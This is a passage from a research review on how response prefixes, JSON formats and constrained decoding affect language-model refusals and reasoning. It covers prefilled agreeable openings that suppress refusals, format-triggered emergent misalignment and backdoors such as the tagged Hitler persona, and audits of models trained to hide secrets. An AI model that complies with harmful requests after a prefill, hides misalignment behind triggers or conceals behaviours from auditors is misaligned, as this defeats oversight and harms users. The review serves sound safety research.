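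*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and an explicit decision before it replies. The effect of this training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. The reply still depends on the preceding text, because when the experimenters overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. A developer using a format prefix with such a model would need to place it after the assessment, or the prefix would replace the assessment.

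### Early in the reply or early in generation

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the words at the start of a reply are also the first ones it generates. Experiments on these models can't show whether it is a word's position or when it was generated that matters. Experiments on diffusion language models can separate the two, because these models start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily in order.

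Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, in *Beyond Token Positions*. Before generation began, they wrote a short refusal at one of five places in a 128-token reply, and the model filled in the rest. The table shows the share of the base versions' replies that were harmful.

| Model | No inserted text | Refusal near the start | Refusal halfway | Refusal three-quarters through |
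|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream 7B | 66.5% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

The refusal was in place before the first step in every case, so the differences between the last three columns come from its position. A refusal near the start had by far the largest effect, but LLaDA's harmful replies halved even when the refusal was three-quarters of the way through. The refusal could affect the text before it because it was already part of the model's input when that text was filled in. Some of the improvement may also come from the scoring, since a refusal in the middle of a reply may have influenced the model that judged it.

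An agreeable sentence had the opposite effect on the chat-trained versions, and this effect was also strongest near the start. Three-quarters of the way through, the sentence still greatly raised LLaDA's rate of harmful replies, but it raised Dream's only from 1.9% to 5.1%.

To test timing, Wang and colleagues chose a generation step and checked whether a refusal word was the model's top prediction for any blank position. If so, they locked the word in place. For the base models, this reduced harmful replies when done in the first few steps and made little difference after about the eighth. This result is less clear-cut than the one for position, since the effect may have faded partly because fewer replies had a refusal word as a top prediction at later steps.

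Unsafe replies often came close to being refusals. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96% of Dream's, a refusal-related word was at some point the top prediction near the start of the reply, but the models kept one in only 4% and 2% of cases. This signal lasted about 21 steps on average in LLaDA's safe replies, compared with 7 in its unsafe ones. The 98% and 96% figures may be too high. Dream's list of refusal-related words includes "information" and "really", and the team screened out common words using only programming problems, where those two would rarely appear.

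Wang and colleagues then changed the software so that it keeps a refusal word that stays likely for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this reduced the share of harmful replies from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Accuracy on maths problems and news classification barely fell.

In an ordinary model, an opening brace comes first both in the text and in the order of writing. The diffusion results suggest that both contribute to an opening's influence, but they may not apply to a brace, because the sentences in these experiments either refused or agreed and a brace does not express either.

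### Neutral openings

Most research on prewritten openings has used prose that agrees to the request or the start of a harmful answer. No published experiment appears to have measured refusals after an opening brace alone, either on harmful requests or on harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. The closest evidence comes from experiments that ask for a format but don't write any of the reply for the model.

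Epifantsev and colleagues tested a format instruction on 154 multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused when asked them without the options. With only the question and options in the prompt, the probability that the reply would start with "I" was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to answer with a single letter cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The instruction had the same effect in the system prompt as in the user's message. When the prompt only described the task as multiple choice, the probability of "I" was between 0.34 and 0.52.

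So a format request can suppress refusals even if it contains no words of agreement. But a single letter is an extreme format, because a model that follows it cannot refuse. A JSON object can contain a refusal in a text field. The experiment also measured only the first token, and a refusal inside a JSON object would come later.

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine how much it matters whether a model has room to refuse. They turned 300 harmful questions into multiple-choice questions whose four options were all harmful, and tested 14 models. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 1% of the open-ended questions in Chinese and on 31% in a multiple-choice version. On the English multiple-choice questions, adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", cut GPT-4o's rate of harmful help from 34.3% to 1.3%. Qwen3-Max's rate fell from 66.0% to 1.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell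 only from 70.0% to 64.7%. The pattern resembles Usman's results on missing information, where a schema with an "unknown" value helped some models and did little for others.

The multiple-choice format alone rarely led to seriously harmful replies. When Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question and the format but replaced the options with harmless ones, the four models they tested gave such replies at most 2% of the time, compared with 27% to 71% with the harmful options. The harmful options had supplied some of the content, as the start of a harmful answer does.

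Models can also abandon a requested format to refuse. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a model had to label 200 items in a structured format, and 192 of its replies were valid. The other eight were refusals or messages of support in prose, all in response to the 22 self-harm items marked as harmful. The model correctly formatted its replies to all 19 self-harm items of a kind that models tend to refuse wrongly. If an opening brace had already been written, none of those eight replies could have begun with prose. The model might then have labelled the item, declined inside the object or returned to prose after the brace, and only an experiment could show which.

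An opening brace probably affects refusals less than an agreeable opening does. Both replace the usual first word of a refusal, but an agreeable opening also implies that help will follow, and in written text a refusal rarely follows agreement. A brace can begin either an answer or a refusal, since programs routinely return errors as JSON. By the earlier refusal arithmetic, it could therefore make refusals rarer or more common.

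Shallow alignment is still a reason to expect some loss of refusals. After a brace, a refusal has to begin several tokens later, following a field name and a quotation mark, where safety training may have changed the model less. Qi and colleagues' measurements don't settle this, because they compared the models token by token on harmful answers, so the later positions all followed harmful text. A model might behave quite differently at the same position after neutral punctuation.

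A result from Howard and colleagues suggests that a model can still refuse after an unusual opening. They sampled replies at a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. On requests that Qwen2.5 7B normally refuses, 43% of the samples departed from its usual opening within the first four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet about 93% of the samples on that benchmark were still refusals, so most of the replies with unfamiliar openings must have been refusals too. Internal measurements taken before these models write a word also predict whether they will refuse. However, the model sampled these openings itself and could produce ones that suited a refusal, whereas a brace supplied by a developer might not.

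The evidence on how neutral openings affect harmless requests comes from training experiments. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusals that open with a fixed statement to models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The models trained with the fixed statement wrongly refused more harmless requests, even when the statement was a neutral phrase that didn't mention safety. Using 15 different openings reduced these refusals, but not as much as leaving the opening out. A neutral opening can therefore become a cue for refusing if training repeatedly pairs it with refusals.

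A whole format can also become such a cue. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, it began to refuse harmless ones too. Training on 210 harmful and 210 harmless questions in the same format avoided this. On 60 new questions of each kind, harmful replies fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of the harmless questions. Developers who want a model to refuse reliably after an opening brace would probably also need to train it on ordinary JSON tasks alongside harmful ones.

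## Measurements inside the model

Starting a model's reply with words of agreement can stop it from refusing, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the model no longer represents the request as harmful or still does and complies anyway. To find out, researchers measure activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its next-token probabilities. Similar measurements can help show whether a format changes how a model works out an answer.

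### What a prefix, a request and a mask can change

Most language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets each token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

A format prefix therefore can't change the activations at the positions of the prompt (prompt-side activations), only those at the positions of the reply (response-side activations). When a developer adds an opening brace to the SmartHome Mini task, the hidden states for "$49.99" in the advertisement stay the same. The state that would have produced the first word of an ordinary reply also stays the same, but the software ignores its prediction.

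A format request is part of the prompt, so it changes the activations from the request onwards. If the request comes after the advertisement, the advertisement's hidden states stay the same, but the reply starts from a different state. If it comes earlier, in a system prompt, it can change the advertisement's hidden states too.

A mask changes the probabilities only after the model has computed them, as the formula in *To Know is to Construct* (2026) shows, so it does not directly change any activations. It affects later activations only if it makes the software pick a different token, which then becomes part of the input, as a prefix would. This includes the tokens of any field names that the mask forces into the reply. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) examines whether the wording of those names acts as an instruction.

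| Method | Prompt-side activations | Response-side activations |
|---|---|---|
| Format request | Change from the request onwards | Change |
| Format prefix | Stay the same | Change from the first inserted token |
| Mask, with the same prompt | Stay the same | Stay the same until the mask leads to a different token |

Every prefix changes the computation in a trivial sense, because the model has to process extra tokens. A prefix could also lead the model to work out a different answer, either by redirecting its intermediate steps or by leaving less room for them. Or it might shift the final choice, say towards "yes", without changing the evidence the model has computed.

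### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher records the activations for harmful and harmless requests and finds a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations contain information about harm.

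However, the model may not use the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens, a related tool that converts a hidden state from a middle layer into next-token scores. A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which editing the activations steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, even though two kinds of lens and a probe had failed to find the answer there.

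Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the model's output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. A variant, often called steering, adds a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers such as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from taking in information from chosen earlier ones. Any of these edits can change the output just by disrupting the model, so a good experiment compares it with a random or irrelevant edit of the same size.

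### Harm without refusal

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) used these methods on models whose replies began with a short agreeable phrase. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful requests without the phrase and 3% with it. Three other small models refused between 63% and 100% without the phrase and at most 5% with it.

A probe at the last token of the prompt separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. The average harm score, out of 1, was 0.975 for harmful requests that Qwen complied with, 0.966 for those it refused without the phrase, and 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon points out that the phrase could not have changed these scores, because it comes after the token that the probe reads. The experiment does show that the model complied with requests that had produced a strong internal signal of harm.

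That signal could still affect the outcome when the opening phrase was weaker. The model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the harm score predicted which ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72.

Kwon then tried to bring refusals back by adding the harm direction to the hidden states at different points in the reply.

| Where the harm signal was added | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
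| Only where the model's own writing begins | 9% |
| First half of the reply | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole reply | 41% |

Some of this effect probably came from general disruption to the model, because random directions restored 14% of refusals in a closely related test, compared with 48% for the harm direction. The "first half" also included the inserted agreeable phrase, and the edit had to cover that phrase to have much effect. When Kwon edited only the tokens that the model had generated, the model refused no more than 3% of requests.

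Kwon got better results by taking the average difference between the model's hidden states when it was refusing and when it was complying, and adding it to the early part of new replies. This restored 74% of refusals, while a random edit of the same size restored none. A cruder edit, replacing the entire hidden state at the point where the model starts writing, restored 100%. A replacement state taken from harmless requests also restored 100%, so that result is not evidence about harm.

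These results fit shallow safety alignment, although the relevant part of the reply is longer than one token here. They don't show whether the phrase turns off a safety mechanism or just makes a helpful continuation more natural.

Kwon stopped the early generated tokens from attending to the phrase. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or blocking attention to the phrase later in the reply, had almost no effect.

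In the same test on the base version of the model, which had no safety training, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. It stayed at 64% in the control. A 7-billion-parameter base model showed a similar drop, from 68% to 30%. Since these models had no trained refusal mechanism to disable, their dependence on the phrase looks like ordinary continuation of text.

Safety training still made some difference. When the knockout made compliance less likely, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. The knockout also left most of the chat model's compliance in place, and it couldn't affect the first generated token, which the model predicts from the last token of the phrase. So ordinary continuation is probably the main cause, but it may not be the only one.

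Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and most of the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters. The drop in refusals also appeared in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but Kwon ran the full set of internal tests on only two small models. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the phrase was less effective and the knockout did not clearly restore refusals. All the openings were prose, so Kwon did not directly measure the effect of an opening brace.

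When the inserted opening introduced a fun fact or a poem, the model also refused at most 7% of harmful requests, but none of the replies after the poem opening contained harmful instructions. A drop in refusals after a neutral opening may therefore mean only that the model has changed the subject, so an experiment with a brace would have to examine what the JSON contains. The harm signal at the opening's position fell even further with the fun fact than with the agreeable phrase, so a weak signal there doesn't show that the model will comply.

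A harm detector that reads only the prompt's activations is unaffected by text inserted into the reply, because later tokens in the transformer can't change earlier activations. *J-Anchor* (2026) bases its defence on the token that marks the assistant's role, which also comes before any inserted text. Such detectors can still be wrong. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training examples, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests from another dataset.

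### Choosing between a brace and a code fence

A model's choice between two ways of presenting JSON can be almost separate from the JSON's content. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B to answer 32 simple sums, such as 73 + 28, in JSON. The model put every reply in a code fence unless the prompt told it not to.

Using the logit lens, the team found that the scores for the brace and the fence separated in layers 20 to 25 of the model's 26. When they copied the hidden states at those layers from a run without a fence into a run with one, the fence disappeared in all ten trials. Adding a direction that favoured the brace removed the fence from every reply, and all the answers were still correct. None of 100 random directions removed the fence.

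This is good evidence that, for easy sums, the choice between a brace and a fence affects only the wording. It is weak evidence about harder problems, because a model can work out 73 + 28 without writing any steps. Both conditions also produced JSON, so the experiment did not compare JSON with reasoning in free text.

### Tool choice after a JSON opening

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a real JSON prefix. Their prompts listed several tools and a user's request, and the reply began with `{{"tool": "`, so the model wrote a tool name next. (The doubled brace was a quirk of their template.) They recorded the hidden state at the final quotation mark and averaged it over a few requests for each tool.

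Adding the difference between two of these averages switched the model to a chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, across eight chat models. Random edits switched at most 3 of 210. In the middle layers of the three models examined most closely, adding the difference worked better than only raising the score of the tool's name. Part of the choice of tool therefore takes place before the last layer, and an edit can still change it after the JSON has begun.

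The team also looked for the right tool in the activations of models that wrote the wrong one. On one benchmark, the base version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the right name only 3% of the time, but the averages identified it 75% of the time. A separate small text encoder, given only the request, identified the right tool 81% of the time. The activations may therefore have reflected what the request was about, rather than an answer that the model had but failed to express.

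Wu and colleagues checked whether the base models had trouble starting the JSON by comparing a bare answer prompt with one followed by the prefix `{"name": "`. The main accuracy studies lacked this kind of test. With the prefix, accuracy in choosing a tool rose from 58% to 80% for Qwen 3 4B but stayed near zero for Gemma 3 4B (2.0% without it and 1.3% with it). The test used 150 requests and only base models, and it did not measure reasoning.

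A further test separated the model's choice from the meaning of the request. Wu and colleagues showed each request twice, with the tools in a different order, and looked at cases where the model's answer changed. A reading from layer 24 of Qwen 3 4B at the end of the prompt matched the model's answer for that order 84 times and its answer for the other order 84 times, which is no better than chance. After the team wrote in the opening of the answer, the counts were 128 and 77.

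Qwen's choice may therefore form only after the answer begins, in which case an opening could influence it. Alternatively, the state at the end of the prompt may mostly reflect how to start the reply. The question needs a new test, because the team measured at the later position only after seeing the first result, and Gemma's choice was already readable at the end of the prompt.

Activations can also help flag wrong tool calls, but they have not clearly beaten simpler methods. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained classifiers on hidden states from the tool name, the arguments and the end of the call. The classifiers separated right calls from wrong ones with 73% to 86% accuracy. Running the model several times and checking whether the calls agreed was 94% to 95% accurate, but it took more computation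 and caught only about 45% of Qwen 7B's wrong calls, compared with 74% for the classifier. Healy and colleagues did not run the same tasks in free text.

### Right answers behind wrong outputs

If a required format made a model write the wrong answer, the right one might still be present in its activations. Research on ordinary text suggests this can happen. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe to choose between several answers a model had generated, and accuracy improved on every task. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 74% of trials where the model had written a wrong one.

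The next-token probabilities may already contain such answers, so a probe isn't always necessary to recover them. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid with an AUROC of 0.964.

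The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.887. "Yes" always had the higher score, but its lead was usually smaller when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states.

Across 90 versions of the prompt and five models, accuracy depended mainly on how strongly the scores favoured one answer, while the ranking of valid and invalid conclusions changed much less. A JSON field that made "yes" more likely for every question could therefore make a model much less accurate, even if the model still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones.

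Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When Villuri and colleagues asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, one order of the options almost perfectly reversed a 4-billion-parameter model's scores. The model had separated the two kinds of conclusion but attached them to the wrong letters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) investigates the same distinction between choosing an answer and connecting it to a symbol in multiple-choice questions. A JSON schema that uses arbitrary codes could have the same problem, so descriptive values such as `valid` and `invalid` seem safer.

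A probe recovered less from larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model gave 82 wrong answers with the ordinary labels, and a probe identified the right answer for 63% of them. An 8-billion-parameter model was 84.8% accurate when it could write freely and 94.3% accurate when the software compared only "yes" and "no". Most of that gap came from 113 replies that contained neither word, so restricting the output mainly recovered answers from badly formatted replies, as in several of the accuracy experiments.

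None of these methods can recover an answer that the model hasn't worked out. When Villuri and colleagues let the smallest model reason at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90%, compared with 81% when they adjusted its scores. The written reasoning probably added computation that the direct answer lacked.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested this more directly by copying hidden states from written reasoning into runs in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Reasoning text can therefore produce internal states that help with the answer, but most of them don't work when copied on their own. This supports the view that a format such as `{"answer": ` can remove some of the model's reasoning, although the experiment did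 not use JSON.

Internal signs of uncertainty have similar limits. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that hidden states were much better than output probabilities at detecting errors on questions built around common misconceptions, but only about as good on three standard question sets. A confidence field may also not reflect the internal signal. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the direction that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the direction behind the model's stated confidence.

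An internal signal of missing knowledge also does not always lead a model to abstain. In Galeone and colleagues' experiments, a probe could perfectly separate questions about real subjects from those about invented ones, such as the capital of a made-up country. Gemma 2 2B still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented subjects. Adding a direction that reliably detected these questions made the model invent even more answers.

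### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have probed the same model's activations for the correct answer, or for its confidence, on the same questions in free text and in JSON. The closest evidence is the length of a model's thinking, which Lee and colleagues found depended on the difficulty of the question and not on whether the prompt required a format. This makes it less likely that the format disrupted the thinking, but two texts of the same length can contain very different reasoning.

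A probe could easily give a misleading answer here. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems (abduction means finding the best explanation). The probe was 100% accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance after they removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the reply.

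Their conclusion that the probe had detected only the task's format is slightly too strong. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing all trace of the dataset would also have removed any real difference in reasoning. But the warning applies to JSON, because a probe that can tell JSON replies from free text may be detecting braces rather than a difference in how the model reasons.

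A better experiment would train a probe to find the correct answer in free-text runs and test it on JSON runs of the same questions, then do the reverse. Some JSON runs should differ from the free-text runs only by an opening brace, with replies of similar length. The most informative questions would be those the model gets right in free text and wrong in JSON. If the probe could still find the right answer just before the model filled in the answer field, and patching showed that the model could use it, the format would probably have interfered with the final choice. If only the free-text run contained a usable answer, the format would more likely have interfered with the reasoning that leads to the answer.

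## Experiments on hidden behaviour that appears only in certain formats

Some models behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when a prompt resembles part of their training data, and the prompt's format can create that resemblance. The best-studied cases involve emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

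Their standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and a second model judges whether the answers are misaligned (broadly, harmful or hostile to people). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time normally and 65% of the time when the wording around the questions evoked coding. Python templates were among the formats that raised the rate.

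The eight questions also come in a JSON version, but there is less evidence about its effect. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) used the plain, JSON and template versions together and reported one combined rate. Its models, trained on bad advice mixed with safety examples, gave misaligned answers between 1.9% and 5.6% of the time. The JSON questions made up a third of the test, so even if every misaligned answer came from them, their rate would be roughly 6% to 17%. The same models gave misaligned answers 19% to 58% of the time when a sentence in the prompt touched on the topic of the bad advice. JSON therefore doesn't seem to be a strong trigger by itself, although a model whose harmful examples were written in JSON might react differently.

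### A Python template as a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They define conditional misalignment as harmful behaviour that a fine-tuned model shows only when the input resembles its harmful training data.

One remedy is to dilute the harmful examples. The team mixed insecure code with ordinary chat conversations in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They asked each model the eight questions 100 times, with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template, a Python string named `my_answer` with "COMPLETE CODE HERE" where the answer should go.

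| Model | Ordinary test, up to 90% insecure code | Template, 20% insecure code | Template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have seen almost no misalignment. With the template, some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up 5% of the training data. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in the same template, so the template alone doesn't cause them. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern as the two OpenAI models.

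The template was a format request in the system prompt, and the model wrote its whole reply itself, so the result is evidence about format cues, not prefixes. Because the template also mentions code, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the topic. A note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer, with no format request, also raised the rate, though less than the code templates did.

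A topic alone can also work as a trigger. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The clearest case of a format trigger comes from a dataset that Betley and colleagues built for a later paper, which contains 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, and about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions includes an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. When asked to use the tags after training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Without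 the tags, it behaved normally. The tags have nothing to do with Hitler, so the model must have learned the connection during fine-tuning.

### Benign training and inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues also tried training models on insecure code first and harmless conversations afterwards, which worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python template, about ten times its rate without the template. The template still had some effect, but the remaining risk was small, with only about 10 misaligned answers in 2,400, all to two of the eight questions. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment under the template, as did models that received harmless examples from a different dataset.

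The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to generalize from it. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well without a system prompt, but became misaligned under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

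The inoculation prompt for the Hitler data was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler in the tagged format. When the inoculation prompt was restored, they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A trigger can therefore require both a format and a particular kind of system prompt, which makes it harder to find by testing either one alone.

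Two changes to the training data weakened these triggers. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt when another model had written the answers, and 11.6% when it had written them itself. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning.

### How training data ties behaviour to format

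Ordinary training data can also connect a format to a behaviour by accident. Developers use many separate datasets to turn a base model into an assistant, and each dataset has its own layout and style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several odd behaviours to these differences. They worked mainly with Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all of its training data.

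In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others. About 65% of the answers in that dataset use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX commands to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of SymPy rose by 50%. Its accuracy fell because it often made up the code's output.

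Tülu 3 had also learned to answer briefly when a prompt looked like a data-extraction task. The team rewrote 1,500 logic questions in that style, with headings such as "Context:", but did not ask for a particular output format. Its replies became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word, and accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which was trained differently, barely changed.

This could explain part of the format tax. Prompts that contain a schema often come from extraction tasks, so a schema might lead a model to skip its reasoning even when the format allows it. But Murray and colleagues did not test JSON, and the comparison with Qwen2 is only indirect evidence that the training data caused the short answers.

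The evidence is stronger for a habit tied to the phrasing of a question. Tülu 3 learned from about 250 training examples to reject false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. It also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. New models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about true inventions, made such false denials less often.

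The format of harmful training data also affects how much misalignment it causes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and unusual aesthetic preferences as Python functions, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. This is probably largely because the standard test questions are closer to requests for advice than to coding tasks.

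The rewriting may have changed more than the format. In one published example, the code contains a security flaw, while the advice version also tells the user that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". A model could learn more about bad intentions from the advice version.

Li and colleagues then tested whether resemblance to the training data predicts misalignment more generally. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far the base model's activations on each one were from its average activation on the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt, because the team averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported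 the result from each model's best layer.

### Stored behaviour or learned association

The Python template could be revealing a harmful character that the model always has but normally hides. Or the model may have learned to answer harmfully only when a prompt resembles its harmful training examples. In both cases, the model would pass the ordinary test.

Mai and Kaczér argue that the model learned to treat the topic of the bad advice as a signal to answer badly, because the topic appeared only with bad answers in their training data. Adding general safety examples didn't break this link, because none of them mentioned the topic. So they copied half of the safety examples and added a sentence from the harmful training prompts to each copy, leaving the good answer unchanged. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B gave misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence on the topic.

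| Safety examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them copied without changes | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a sentence from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

All four versions added the same number of examples, so the difference came from the extra sentence. The model still gave misaligned answers at least 93% of the time when users directly asked for advice in the harmful domain, so the training had changed which prompts led to the harmful behaviour without removing it.

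Measurements inside the models are also evidence against a single hidden character. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model. In Qwen2.5 32B, the directions for bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences, which share a chat format, had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 would mean identical directions). The directions for bad medical advice and the same advice written as code had a similarity of 0.46, so format seemed to matter more than subject here. In another test, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

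However, the association extends beyond code. With the Python template, Dubiński and colleagues' models gave harmful answers about subjects such as gender roles and ruling the world, which don't appear in a dataset of insecure code. The most plausible reading is that, during fine-tuning, the models learn a broad range of harmful behaviour and when to produce it. A format can then trigger that behaviour, but only if training has connected the two.

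By this account, an opening brace would not bring out misalignment in a model that had never been trained on harmful data in JSON or a similar format. If a developer had fine-tuned a model on flawed JSON, the brace might trigger misalignment, because the reply would begin like the flawed examples. These experiments changed only the prompt, so they can't show whether the brace would be enough when the prompt lacks the cues that accompanied those examples.

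A developer in that position would probably need good examples in JSON as well as general safety data. Mai and Kaczér point out that their method covers format triggers only if the training prompts contain them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found a similar limit when harmless training data led to bad behaviour on a privacy test. General safety data left most of the problem in place, but adding 50 good examples from the test's domain to 1,000 training examples reduced the rate of bad behaviour to the original model's level.

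### How auditors use prefills

Someone who doesn't know what went wrong in training is unlikely to guess the trigger. Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for such triggers by combining features of prompts, such as a restriction on the response format, and reusing the combinations that produce the worst replies. They used it to find that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. Because the tool looks for the worst cases, its success rates don't measure how often users would meet them.

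Auditors can also search with prefills, by writing the beginning of an admission so that the information the model withholds becomes the natural continuation. These prefills are much more leading than an opening brace because they supply content.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to keep a secret. One gave advice suited to a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed instructions encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, without revealing them. A third gave hints about a secret word. The team began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and gave the continuation to a smaller model, which tried to guess the secret.

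With prefills, the smaller model succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Prefills were much less effective for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it. Asking for the word in another language helped. The success rates are not directly comparable, since the gender task had two possible answers and the instruction task allowed five guesses. Each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, which may make it easier to extract than something a model learned over long training.

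Prefills helped less in a more open-ended investigation. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. Adding a simple prefilling tool did not improve this rate. The agent often supplied openings that the model would probably have written anyway, which could reveal little.

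The agent's success rate rose to 51.6% when another model generated a varied set of prompts and prefills for it. The gain came mostly from models trained on documents about their behaviour. The hardest group had been trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing, and no tool tested raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### False leads

The *AuditBench* agent made ten predictions in each run and succeeded if any one of them was right, so it could have a high success rate even if nine in ten of its predictions were wrong. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten.

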